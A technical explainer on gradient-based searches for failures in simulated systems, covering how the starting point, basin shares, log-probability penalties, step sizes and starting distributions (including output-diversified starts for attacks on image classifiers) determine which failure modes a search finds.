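# Starting points in gradient-based searches for failures: what they cause a search to miss, and the remedies

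## What a gradient search for failures does

A gradient search for failures tests a system, usually in simulation. It starts from one input, measures how badly the system does, works out which small change to the input would make the result worse, makes that change, and repeats until the system fails or no small change makes the result worse. Engineers use such searches on drone controllers, power grids, robot arms and neural networks, mostly because the failures they worry about are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. A well-known weakness of the method is that each run finds at most one failure, while most systems can fail in several ways, so what the tester learns depends heavily on where the run started.

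### Inputs, severity and the failure threshold

The *system under test* is the controller, classifier, model or structure whose failures the tester wants to find. Its *input* here is whatever the tester varies. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) gives a typical example. Five or ten drones fly to a goal through wind, and the group must stay connected although each drone can communicate only over a limited distance. The system under test is the planned paths and the controllers that follow them. The input is 1,280 numbers that describe what the designer cannot control, namely the wind and the strength of the links between drones.

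*Severity* is a number that says how badly the system does on an input. For the drones, Dawson and Fan simulate 30 seconds of flight and compute

$$S = 10\,d + \max_t \frac{1}{\lambda_2(t) + 0.01}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the formation to the goal at the end of the flight. The quantity $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, the graph Laplacian, that records how strongly each pair of drones is connected. It is zero exactly when the group has split into parts that cannot reach each other. A fully split formation therefore scores 100 on the second term, while a formation with $\lambda_2 = 1$ throughout scores just under 1.

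An input counts as a failure when its severity passes a *threshold*. Sometimes the threshold has an obvious physical meaning, but sometimes the tester has to work it out from experience. For example, Dawson and Fan found that in another of their test problems, a system that keeps an F-16 jet from hitting the ground, a score of 15 or more meant a crash. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) use a cost that falls as danger rises, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, and count a failure when the cost drops below the threshold. Severity is the negative of this cost, so the two conventions are equivalent.

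Image classifiers fit the same scheme. A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. If the input is the pixels of the picture, a natural severity is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one, with a threshold of zero. The tester can also vary the scene and have a simulator draw the picture. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their input is two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. A simulator draws what the camera would see, and a failure is a picture in which the network misses the runway.

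The last element is the *input distribution*, the expected probability of each input in use. For the runway detector, this is how often an approaching aircraft is at each angle and distance. A search for failures can run without an input distribution because severity alone determines its direction, but judging whether a failure is common or rare requires one.

### Climbing the severity surface

Think of severity as the height of a landscape in which every point is an input. The *gradient* at a point is the direction in which the height rises fastest, together with how fast it rises. Gradient ascent takes a step in that direction, works out the gradient again at the new point, and continues:

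$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla S(x_k)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Suppose there is a single input $x$, the severity is $S(x) = 10 - (x-3)^2$, and anything above 9 is a failure. Start at $x = 0$, where the severity is 1 and the slope is 6. With $\eta = 0.25$ the search moves to 1.5, where the severity is 7.75, and then to 2.25, where it is about 9.4. That is a failure after two steps. Left to run, the search halves its distance to $x = 3$ at every step.

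In a real test, nobody writes severity down as a formula, so the slope has to be computed another way. If the simulator and the system under test are both programs made of differentiable operations, software can apply the chain rule through every line of them. This is called *automatic differentiation*, and it is also used to train neural networks. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) applies it to an inverted pendulum, a rod that a small neural network keeps upright by applying torque at its base. The input is a sequence of disturbing torques, one for each tenth of a second over five seconds. Differentiating through both the physics and the network shows how a slightly harder push at the twelfth step, for example, would change everything after it.

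Computing gradients made a run two to three times slower for Dawson and Fan. When the input is large, this is still much faster than changing each number slightly in turn and simulating again, which would take 1,280 extra simulations per step for the drones.

A gradient search needs a graded measure of severity. If the test returns only "failed" or "did not fail", the slope is zero nearly everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. Moss and colleagues' test of the runway detector has this form, and they fitted a statistical model to the yes-or-no results instead of following a gradient. Delecki and colleagues measured a distance to failure for every safe run and let the score improve smoothly as that distance shrank. For the pendulum, the distance was how far the rod's angle stayed from half a radian, beyond which the controller cannot recover it. Similarly, the drones' links in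 Dawson and Fan's simulator fade out smoothly around the communication range, where a hard cut-off would have left no slope.

The one-input example above was easy because it has one peak, and every start leads there. In optimisation this is called the *convex* case. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and such a function has no dips except its lowest one. Failure search looks for peaks, so the function that needs to be convex is severity turned upside down. If it is, any *local optimum*, a point that no small change can improve on, is also the best point overall.

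Severity is rarely like this. Suppose one sequence of pushes topples the pendulum to the left and its mirror image topples it to the right. The midpoint between the two inputs is no push at all, which leaves the pendulum standing. In the convex case, the midpoint would have to be at least as severe as the milder of the two ends, so it would be a failure too. The pendulum's severity therefore has at least two separate peaks with safe inputs between them, and gradient ascent from the foot of one cannot detect the other. Corso and colleagues write that the problem for autonomous systems in general is usually non-convex and can have many local optima.

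### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the probability of failure

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that all go by the name of looking for failures. *Falsification* asks for any input that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* asks for the failing input with the highest probability under the input distribution. *Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system will fail when inputs arrive according to that distribution. In symbols, with $p(x)$ for the input distribution and $F$ for the set of failing inputs:

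$$\text{find } x \in F, \qquad \arg\max_{x \in F} p(x), \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr(x \in F)$$

A fourth aim often accompanies these: to find every distinct *failure mode*, meaning every group of failing inputs that are connected or otherwise similar enough to count as one way of failing. Moss and colleagues list a similar goal. They want to find the entire set of failure regions so that developers know what to work on.

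Delecki and colleagues use a toy problem small enough to solve for all four aims at once. The input is one number drawn from the standard bell curve, and the system fails when the number is above 5 or below −5.

| Aim | Answer in the toy problem | If the search never sees the left-hand tail |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 7 will do | No loss |
| Most probable failure | Just above 5 or just below −5, a tie | No loss |
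| Probability of failure | About 5.7 in 10 million | The estimate is half of what it should be |
| Every failure mode | Both tails | One of the two modes is missing |

If the left-hand limit moves from −5 to −6, failures on that side become much rarer. The most probable failure is then just above 5, and a search that covers only the right-hand tail finds it. Its estimate of the failure probability is also nearly right, because the left-hand tail now holds only about a third of one per cent of the total. But the search still finds only one of the two modes. Missing a mode can make little difference to the first three tasks, even when that mode is all that a tester with the fourth aim wanted to know about.

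Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the probability of failure also accomplishes the other tasks, because the estimate comes with a distribution of failures from which one can pick an example or the most likely case. This holds if the distribution covers every failure region. But an estimate can be accurate to a fraction of a per cent and still leave out a rare region, so an accurate estimate is only weak evidence that the search has found them all.

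This confusion causes practical problems. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model that learns to generate collisions at a four-way intersection, where another car may arrive from any branch. Collisions with cars from the north were far more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed failures that began on the other branches. Dawson and Fan found a worse case in their baseline, which runs plain gradient ascent on a small population of candidate failures while a second search repairs the design against them. For both the drones and a power grid, the repaired designs appeared to handle every failure the baseline had predicted, but they still showed a long tail of failures on 100,000 randomly drawn inputs.

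Some recent studies measure the aims separately. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures both the share of generated runs that end in a collision and coverage, which is how much of the full variety of failures the runs capture. *SimFusion* (2026), on testing automated driving systems, has one research question about detecting failures and another about how diverse they are.

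### Probability is not severity

How badly a system does on an input can't be inferred from how likely the input is, or vice versa. The pendulum is the simplest example. Delecki and colleagues found that it could fall to the floor in either direction, but that typical falls in one direction needed much less likely disturbances, with an average log-likelihood of −28.1 against −17.4. Going by those averages, a typical disturbance behind the less likely fall has a probability density about 44,000 times lower. This ratio compares single sequences of pushes. How often each kind of fall happens also depends on how many sequences lead to it, so one kind isn't necessarily 44,000 times less frequent.

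Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, report the likelihood and severity of failures separately. They added errors to a self-driving truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. For each simulated collision, they recorded the log-probability of the errors and measured severity as the squared relative speed at impact. The severe collisions were generally less likely, so sorting the collisions by probability would have put minor ones at the top.

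Many searches nonetheless climb a mixture of severity and likelihood, because someone who flies drones in light wind has little interest in a failure that requires a hurricane. Dawson and Fan add the logarithm of the input's probability density to the severity, so an input a thousand times less likely than another always has to score about 6.9 points higher on severity to rank equally. If two failures are equally severe, the more likely one always scores higher. This suits a search for the most probable failure, but someone who wants to find every failure mode should be aware of it.

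For a decision about expected losses, it makes sense to multiply each failure's probability by its severity, which gives rare failures less weight. But the probabilities are often the least certain numbers in the analysis, and a failure that looks rare under an assumed distribution may be common on the road. Dawson and Fan name the need for a known input distribution as a notable limitation of their method. Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's real sensor noise and chose a distribution intended as an upper bound on it.

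### Why use gradients, and what happens without them

The simplest alternative is to run simulations on inputs drawn at random from the input distribution until one fails. If the failure probability is one in a million, this takes a million simulations on average. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations of the truck, which took 26 hours, and saw no collision. A simpler driving model failed in 40 per cent of random runs, so random testing works well for poor systems but becomes less effective as they improve.

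Gradients help because each simulation then gives the search a direction to move in next. Delecki and colleagues compared three ways of drawing failures of the pendulum. Random testing produced a failure in 0.3 per cent of draws, a sampler that aimed at failures without gradients did worse at 0.02 per cent, and a sampler guided by gradients reached 98 per cent. (Unlike plain climbing, samplers keep some randomness at every step.) Using gradients requires access to the simulator and the system, both of which must be differentiable. Commercial driving software often is not differentiable, or its owner would rather not give access to its internals. Warner and colleagues treated the truck's planner as a black box.

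Searches without gradients also mostly work by improving on what they have already found, so they share the weakness. Warner and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to disturb the truck. It caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of its test runs, but they report that the collisions followed much the same pattern. A second method, which learns a distribution of failures, caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of runs, but its failures were more varied and more likely to occur.

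Sources disagree about how far other gradient-free methods escape the problem. CMA-ES, a popular choice, draws a cloud of candidate inputs, keeps the best and shifts the cloud towards them. Corso and colleagues call it effective for global optimisation. Dang (2018), in slides on testing control systems, classes it as a stochastic local search, which is biased towards a local optimum and sensitive to where it begins. Both descriptions can be fair, because a wide cloud can step over a small peak that would trap gradient ascent, but once it has shrunk onto a large peak it is no better than gradient ascent at finding a second one some distance away.

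## How the starting point decides which failure is found

With a fixed severity function, step length and stopping rule, plain gradient ascent always reaches the same endpoint from the same start. The starts that lead to a given local optimum make up its *basin of attraction*, so chance affects the result only by determining which basin the start falls in.

### Basins and their shares

Chen (2018), in *Statistical Inference with Local Optima*, works out the consequences for statisticians, who often fit a model by climbing a likelihood surface from many random starts and keeping the highest point. The mathematics carries over to failure search unchanged. Let $A_i$ be the basin of peak $i$ and $\pi$ the *starting distribution*, from which the tester draws starts. The *basin share* of the peak is the probability that a start lands in its basin:

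$$q_i = \int_{A_i} \pi(x)\,dx$$

This is also the chance that a single run ends at peak $i$. If the tester runs the search from $n$ independent starts, which is known as *multistart*, the chance that every run misses the peak is

$$(1-q_i)^n$$

To reduce this chance to $\delta$, the tester needs at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-q_i)$ starts. When $q_i$ is small, 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) requires about $3/q_i$ starts.

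If a failure mode contains several peaks, its share is the sum of theirs. A peak below the failure threshold also has a share, and every search that starts within that share finds no failure. The slope is also zero at saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. But Chen shows that a random start has probability zero of ending at a saddle point if the surface is smooth and its critical points are well separated.

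Basins are hard to map, so Chen also calculates how many starts are enough to find the highest peak when its basin is replaced with a ball around the peak. The ball is larger if the surface curves down sharply at the peak and smaller if the curvature can change quickly nearby. The bound is safe, but calculating it requires information about the peak that a tester looking for unknown failures doesn't have.

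### The two-peak example

Basin share is easy to confuse with the probability of the failure, or with its severity. A one-dimensional example separates them. The input $y$ is standard normal, and the severity is

$$S(y) = \max\left(1-\frac{|y-2|}{6},\; 1-\frac{|y+4|}{2}\right)$$

The system fails when the severity is at least 0.9. The graph has two pointed peaks, a broad one at 2 and a narrow one at −4. Their slopes meet between them where $(2-y)/6 = (y+4)/2$, which gives $y = -2.5$. A small-step search climbs to 2 if it starts above −2.5 and to −4 if it starts below.

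| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2 | −4 |
| Severity at the peak | 1 | 1 |
| Failing inputs | 1.4 to 2.6 | −4.2 to −3.8 |
| Probability of the failure | 0.076 | 0.000059 |
| Basin | Above −2.5 | Below −2.5 |
| Basin share, with starts from the input distribution | 0.9938 | 0.0062 |

The two peaks are equally severe, so severity does not favour the common failure. One run is enough to find a failure, because every start ends at a peak that fails, but finding both usually takes many more. Twenty starts miss the rare failure with probability $0.9938^{20}$, or 88 per cent, and most testers would read twenty runs that all end at 2 as a consistent result. The search needs 481 starts for a 95 per cent chance of finding the rare failure at least once.

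Random testing needs about 51,000 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of drawing the rare failure directly. The search needs far fewer because it can start anywhere in the basin, which is about 105 times as probable as the failing interval inside it. The search also gives a more balanced sample, since the rare failure makes up 1 in 160 of the failures it finds, compared with about 1 in 1,300 of those found by random testing.

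Comparing 481 with 51,000 overstates the search's advantage, though, because each start requires a whole run of simulations. With $\eta = 0.8$, steps on the rare side are 0.4, just short enough never to jump over the failing interval. If runs stop at the first failure, they take about 12 simulations on average. At the two- to threefold slowdown that Dawson and Fan reported for gradients, 481 runs take as long as 12,000 to 18,000 plain simulations. The search is still clearly faster, but if each run took longer than about 105 plain simulations, random testing would find the rare failure sooner.

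### Starts where inputs are common, and wide basins

The rare basin in the example covers everything below −2.5, but its share is small because the starts come from the input distribution, which puts little weight there. If the tester drew starts evenly between −5 and 5 instead, its share would be 25 per cent. Drawing from the input distribution is still a natural default because the tester already has it, and Dawson and Fan draw their first candidate failures this way.

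The width of a basin has a separate effect. The common peak's gentle slope extends 4.5 units towards the rare peak, whose steep slope extends only 1.5 units in return. If the rare peak's slope were as gentle as the common one's, the basins would meet halfway between the peaks, at −1. The rare basin would then receive 16 per cent of starts, and a set of twenty starts would miss it only 3 per cent of the time.

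With many inputs, small differences in the width of basins become enormous differences in volume. *Why Deep Learning Generalizes* (2022) makes this argument about training neural networks, where a slightly more stable optimum has a vastly larger basin. The drone problem has 1,280 inputs, so if one basin is 1 per cent wider than another in every direction, its volume is about 340,000 times larger. If starts were spread evenly over the space, the shares that fell in the two basins would differ by the same factor.

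In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) measured how much basins vary in size for soft discs squeezed into a box. Each stable packing is a local minimum of the energy, so the search goes downhill instead of uphill, but the geometry is the same. For 16 discs, they drew ten random lines through the space of possible arrangements, ran a search from each of a million points along every line, and recorded the length each basin covered. The lengths followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, with many small basins and a few huge ones. Earlier measurements they cite found the same distribution for basin volumes. Basins on severity surfaces may be less unequal, but a tester has no reason to assume that they are similar in size.

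### Adding the log-probability to the objective

Searches that favour plausible failures, such as Dawson and Fan's, climb severity plus the log-probability of the input. For standard normal inputs the log-probability is $-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ plus a constant. With a weight $w$ on severity, the search climbs

$$J(x) = w\,S(x) - \tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

Consider a pointed peak at distance $r$ from the origin, with severity falling at rate $s$ on every side. A step of length $h$ from the peak towards the origin reduces the severity term by $wsh$. It also shortens the distance from $r$ to $r-h$, which raises the other term by $rh - \tfrac12h^2$. The total change is

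$$\Delta J = (r - ws)\,h - \tfrac12 h^2$$

For a short step the first term decides. If $ws$ exceeds $r$, the objective falls and the peak remains a local maximum. If $ws$ is smaller than $r$, the objective rises and the search leaves the peak, even when it started exactly on top of it. (At exact equality the squared term just saves the peak.)

The pull towards the origin equals the distance from it, so it weakens as the search moves in. The search stops at distance $ws$, where the two forces balance, provided the slope extends that far in. If the slope ends farther out, the optimum disappears, and the starting points that would have led to it lead to another peak.

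In the two-peak example, the rare peak has $r = 4$ and $s = 1/2$, so it stays in place for weights of 8 or more. The common peak has $r = 2$ and $s = 1/6$, so it stays in place only for weights of 12 or more.

| Weight on severity | Optimum on the common side (severity) | Optimum on the rare side (severity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 (0.69) | None |
| 6 | 1.00 (0.83) | −3.00 (0.50) |
| 8 | 1.33 (0.89) | −4.00 (1.00) |
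| 10 | 1.67 (0.94) | −4.00 (1.00) |
| 12 | 2.00 (1.00) | −4.00 (1.00) |

Below a weight of 5, the rare side has no optimum. Between 5 and 7.6 it has one, but the severity there is under 0.9. So for any weight below 7.6, no run ends at the rare failure, and the formula for the number of starts no longer helps because the share of starts that lead there is zero. Some runs may still pass through the failing interval, which is a good reason to record every input the search visits and not only the endpoints.

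The search also loses the common failure at weights below 8.4, because the slope there is so gentle that the optimum is not a failure. Between 7.6 and 8.4, the search can therefore end at the rare failure but not at the common one. The log-probability term removes peaks that are far out relative to their steepness, so it doesn't always favour the nearer failure. When peaks are about equally steep, it removes the farther ones. For example, if the common peak were as steep as the rare one, any weight from 4 up to 7.6 would keep the common failure and lose the rare one.

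Most real peaks are rounded. The slope at the top of a rounded peak is zero, so the log-probability term always moves the optimum slightly towards the origin. An optimum remains only if the side of the peak facing the origin is steep enough that, somewhere on it, the weight times the slope equals the distance from the origin.

Structural reliability engineers use the same inequality when searching for the *design point*, the most probable failing input when the inputs are standard normal. *Two improved algorithms for reliability analysis* measures the search's progress with the function $\tfrac12\|u\|^2 + c\,|G(u)|$, where $G$ is zero on the boundary between safe and failing inputs. Its theorem that each step is in a descent direction for this function requires $c$ to exceed $\|u\|/\|\nabla G(u)\|$, so the weight $c$ times the slope $\|\nabla G(u)\|$ must again exceed the distance $\|u\|$.

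The agreement follows from a standard result about replacing a constraint with a penalty. *Implicit shock tracking using an optimization-based high-order discontinuous Galerkin method* (2019), on computing shock waves in fluids, relies on the same result. Every local solution of the constrained problem remains a local optimum of the penalised one if the penalty weight is above the largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the objective value at the solution changes as the constraint is relaxed. For the nearest point on a failure boundary, the multiplier is $r/s$. A tester could in principle set the weight above $r/s$ for the farthest failure of interest, but $r$ and $s$ are unknown until that failure has been found.

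A weight of one isn't necessarily low, because its effect also depends on the scale of the severity measure. Dawson and Fan use a weight of one, but a drone formation that has split apart scores 100 on their measure. Multiplying severity by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight by ten, so two testers who use the same formula but scale severity differently can end up with different sets of reachable failures.

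### Flat regions

Even a graded severity can be flat in places. Suppose the simulator in the two-peak example can't detect severities below 0.5 and returns zero for them. The surface is then flat between −3 and −1, and about 16 per cent of starts land there and never move. Only starts between −5 and −3 reach the rare peak. Its share of starts drops from 0.0062 to 0.00135, and the number of starts needed for 95 per cent confidence of finding it rises from 481 to about 2,200. Fewer starts reach the common failure too, but many still do.

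Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, show the problem on a standard model of a car's automatic transmission. They tested the requirement that whenever the engine reaches 4,770 revolutions per minute, it must stay above 1,000 for the next second. They searched for violations with CMA-ES, the gradient-free method that moves a group of candidates towards the best ones, and scored each simulation by how close it came to breaking the requirement. They started 50 runs from random inputs and gave each 2,500 simulations, and 12 of the runs found a violation.

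They then combined the first requirement with a second, about the car's speed. The input that broke the original requirement still counted as a failure, but none of the runs found it, because the extra requirement had changed the surface between the starts and the failure. A third requirement involved the gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The score was constant over large regions, and CMA-ES almost always stopped at once because all its candidates scored the same. CMA-ES is random, so its starts have no fixed basins, but the formula for missing a failure in $n$ independent runs still holds if $q$ is the chance that one run succeeds. The experiment shows that this chance can fall from about a quarter to nearly nothing while the system and its failure stay the same.

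### Step size, momentum and projection

Basins also depend on the search procedure. In the two-peak example, a tester who tuned the step length on the common peak might settle on $\eta = 4$, which reaches the peak from 0 in three steps. On the steep rare side, the same setting gives steps of 2 units. A search started at −3 jumps back and forth between −3 and −5 and never finds a failure. A search started at −4.1 is already at a failure, but its next step takes it to −2.1, in the other basin, and it then climbs to the common peak. With this setting, the search registers the rare failure only when it starts almost directly on it. The chance of finding it per run drops from 0.0062 to about 0.00006, no better than a random test.

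Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can also take a search across a boundary. It makes little difference in this example because only starts below about −5.5 could gather enough speed to overshoot the rare peak and escape. The effect is larger on other surfaces. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, ran several methods from the same 170,607 starts on a system of three particles with four energy minima. They counted the starts that ended at a different minimum from the one that small, plain downhill steps would reach.

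| Method | Starts that ended at a different minimum |
|---|---|
| FIRE (uses momentum), short steps | 3.7% |
| FIRE, long steps | 11.2% |
| L-BFGS (estimates curvature from recent steps) | 6.4% to 16.8%, depending on settings |
| Conjugate gradient | 22.9% |
| BFGS (keeps a fuller estimate of curvature) | 23.5% |

With some methods, basins broke up into separate pieces, so two nearly identical starts could end at different minima. With conjugate gradient and BFGS, this happened because steps were long enough to land in another basin. Shorter steps helped FIRE but did not always help L-BFGS.

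The disagreement grows with the number of inputs. Suryadevara and colleagues compared FIRE and L-BFGS with a slow, accurate solver that follows the true downhill path. For packings of about 64 discs (126 dimensions) or more, the fast methods practically never reached the same minimum as the true path from a random start. These packings have a huge number of minima, so the disagreement may be much smaller in a system with a handful of failure modes. But a basin share depends on the search procedure as well as the system, so a share measured with one optimiser may not hold for another.

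*Projection* has a similar effect. Testers often restrict the inputs to an allowed range and move any step that leaves it back to the nearest allowed point. If the two-peak search had to stay between −3 and 3, every start below −2.5 would get stuck at −3, with a severity of 0.5. The limit creates an endpoint where the original surface had no peak. With several inputs, the search can also slide along the edge of the allowed region and enter a basin it would not have reached without the limit.

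### When the likely failure has the small basin

In *RADIUM*, a later version of Dawson and Fan's method, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) express the common view that searches lose variety when they greedily seek the most severe or most likely failures. Repeated runs concentrate on the failures with large basin shares. These are the most probable failures in the two-peak example, but they need not be in other problems, even though testers often assume that the failures a search keeps returning are the common ones.

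Two test functions in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) show how much the share of starts that lead to a failure can differ from its share of all failures. Both functions have two standard normal inputs. In one, the system fails if the first input reaches 4 or the second reaches 5, which makes the second failure about 110 times less probable. From most starts, severity rises gently with the first input, so the search climbs to the likelier failure. But if the second input starts above about 1.5, the search usually climbs to the less likely one. The formula implies that about 7 per cent of starts drawn from the input distribution lead to the less likely failure, which accounts for under 1 per cent of all failures.

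The other function, known as the meatball, has its most probable failure about 4.3 units to the left of the origin, with a deep dip in severity in between. A search that starts near the origin climbs away from the dip, and so away from that failure. Kinnear and DiazDelaO consider it very unlikely that a gradient path from a random draw reaches it. By a rough calculation from their formula, about 4 per cent of draws do, because they happen to fall on the far side of the dip. Nearly all the others climb to failures above or below the origin, none of them closer than about 5.2 units, where the probability density is at least 100 times lower. A tester who ran twenty searches from random draws would miss the most probable failure about 44 per cent of the time, and would be wrong to assume that the most frequent endpoint was the most probable failure.

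## Choosing where to start

The tester can choose the starting distribution, which determines the share of runs that each basin receives, but can't change how wide the basins are. Some distributions require no knowledge of the system, while others use its outputs, a model that predicts its failures, or records of past failures.

### The nominal input and ordinary draws

The simplest starting point is the *nominal input*, the one the designer expects in normal use, such as still air for the drones, no push for the pendulum, or the original photograph for an image classifier. A search from there gives the same result every time, so one run is enough, and the failure it finds is often close to normal operation. This makes it a good check to repeat after every change to the system. But repeating the search on an unchanged system never finds a second failure. In the two-peak example, where the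 nominal input is 0, the search always ends at the common failure.

The slope at the nominal input can also be zero, in which case a search that starts there never moves. Suppose the pendulum's severity is smooth and every sequence of pushes is exactly as severe as its mirror image. If the slope at "no push" were not zero, a slight push one way would raise the severity and the same push the other way would lower it, but the two pushes must be equally severe.

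Attacks on image classifiers also began using random starts to reduce the chance that slopes on a complicated surface would mislead them. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) credits Tramèr and colleagues with introducing these starts. Their method moved each pixel up or down by the same amount, so it could never start from most of the allowed changes. A later method used uniform noise instead.

Another option is to draw starting points from the input distribution. These draws reflect what the tester knows about which inputs occur together, such as gusts that last several seconds, so every run starts from a situation that could arise. However, as the two-peak example showed, they seldom land in a basin of uncommon inputs.

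### Wider draws and even coverage

One remedy is to draw starting points from a wider version of the input distribution. Another is to ignore the input distribution and spread them evenly over a bounded range. Both work well in the two-peak example.

| Starting distribution | Share of the rare basin | Starts for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal input only | 0 | Never |
| Input distribution | 0.0062 | 481 |
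| Standard deviation doubled | 0.11 | 27 |
| Standard deviation tripled | 0.20 | 14 |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 0.083 | 35 |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 0.25 | 11 |

Uniform starting points cover only the range the tester chooses. Searches started from points drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 would never find the rare failure, however many the tester ran.

Independent uniform draws also leave gaps and clusters by chance. *Latin hypercube sampling* avoids this for each input separately. For $n$ starts, it cuts the range of every input into $n$ equal slices and places the starts so that each slice contains exactly one. With four starts between −5 and 5, the lowest slice runs from −5 to −2.5. That slice lies entirely within the rare basin, so four starts are certain to find the rare failure, whereas independent sampling needs eleven draws for a 95 per cent chance. A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list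 of points in which later points fill the gaps between earlier ones, so the tester can add more starts without discarding the first ones.

A quarter of uniform starts end at the rare failure, although it is about 1,300 times less probable than the common one. The tester therefore has to calculate the probabilities separately, and some failures may be too improbable to matter.

### What happens with many inputs

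Spreading starts evenly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are ten inputs and a basin covers a quarter of the range of each. A uniformly random start lands in the basin with probability $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million, so a 95 per cent chance of hitting it takes about 3.1 million starts.

Arranging the starts more carefully doesn't help much. Cutting each of the ten ranges into quarters divides the box into 1,048,576 cells, and a thousand starts can occupy at most a thousand of them. Latin hypercube sampling ensures that a quarter of the starts fall in the right quarter of any one input's range, but a start has to be in the right quarter for all ten inputs. With the 1,280 inputs of Dawson and Fan's drone problem, even a basin that covers 99 per cent of every range receives about 2.6 starts in a million.

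These figures apply when the basin depends on all ten inputs. If it depends on only two, its share is 1 in 16 and 47 uniform starts are enough. It therefore helps to find out which inputs affect severity before choosing the starts.

Widening the draws causes a different problem when there are many inputs, because almost every search then starts from a combination of inputs that would almost never occur. A draw from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions typically lies about $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and tripling the standard deviation moves it to about $3\sqrt d$. With one input, 61 per cent of the tripled draws still fall within the distance from the origin that contains 99 per cent of ordinary draws. With ten inputs, only about 1 per cent do, and with a hundred, practically none do.

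Widening can also reduce the share of starting points that land in the basins it was meant to reach. For example, a basin in which all ten inputs lie between −1 and 1 receives 2.2 per cent of ordinary draws, but only about 1.5 in a million when the spread of every input is tripled. Kinnear and DiazDelaO do not assume that widening makes failures more frequent, and they reject uniform sampling in a box for problems with many inputs. If the tester knows which input leads to the rare basin, widening only that input avoids this problem. In the two-peak example with nine irrelevant inputs added, this keeps the rare basin's share at 0.20 and leaves the other nine at ordinary values.

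### Starts spread by the system's output

Image classifiers have many inputs. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. The tester looks for a way to make the classifier choose a wrong label by changing each number by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8/255 of the brightness range. The usual search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. At each step it moves every number up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the slope, and projects the result back into the allowed range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger search.

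Uniform noise spreads these searches out poorly because it hardly changes the classifier's outputs. If an output is linear and all $d$ pixels affect it equally strongly, the effects of independent uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, and the typical change is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output gives a change proportional to $\varepsilon d$, which is $\sqrt{3d}$ times larger, or 96 times for 3,072 pixels.

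Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed *Output Diversified Sampling*, which spreads the starts in the space of outputs instead. For a classifier with $C$ possible labels, $f(x)$ is the list of $C$ scores it gives to the picture $x$. Each start takes four steps:

1. Draw a first point $x_0$ at random from the allowed changes to the picture.
2. Draw a direction $w$ in output space, consisting of one random number between −1 and 1 for each label.
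3. Change the picture so that the scores move in this direction, using

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_k + \eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\big(w^\top f(x_k)\big)\right)$$

where Proj is the same projection. Tashiro and colleagues usually do this twice, with $\eta = \varepsilon$.

4. Start the ordinary attack from the resulting picture, and draw a new $w$ for the next start.

With ten labels, the random direction that spreads the starts has ten numbers instead of 3,072, and the gradient converts it into pixel changes. Tashiro and colleagues measured the spread by generating ten starts for each of 100 pictures and averaging the distance between the starts' outputs. The average was 6.41 with their method, 0.38 with uniform noise, and 0.43 after two ordinary attack steps, so the gain comes from the random direction in output space and not just from the two extra steps.

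They then compared attacks with equal computation, counting the two preparatory steps as part of the attack. Each attack had 20 starts per picture.

| Test set | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 43.5% | 42.3% |

Against six other defended classifiers, the new starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 17 percentage points, whereas going from one uniform start to 20 had lowered it by at most 3.2 points. The new starts also changed the ranking, moving the classifier that was third with uniform starts, at 56.5 per cent, to last, at 39.5 per cent. A tuned version of the attack matched the best earlier result on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 steps per picture instead of 180,000.

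A single output-diversified start is sometimes worse than a uniform one, because a random direction may not help the search, so the method needs several starts. The experiments count a picture as a failure once any attack on it succeeds, so they show that the method finds failures that uniform starts miss, but not that it finds every way a picture can fail. The method also can't distinguish between two failures that produce the same outputs in different ways.

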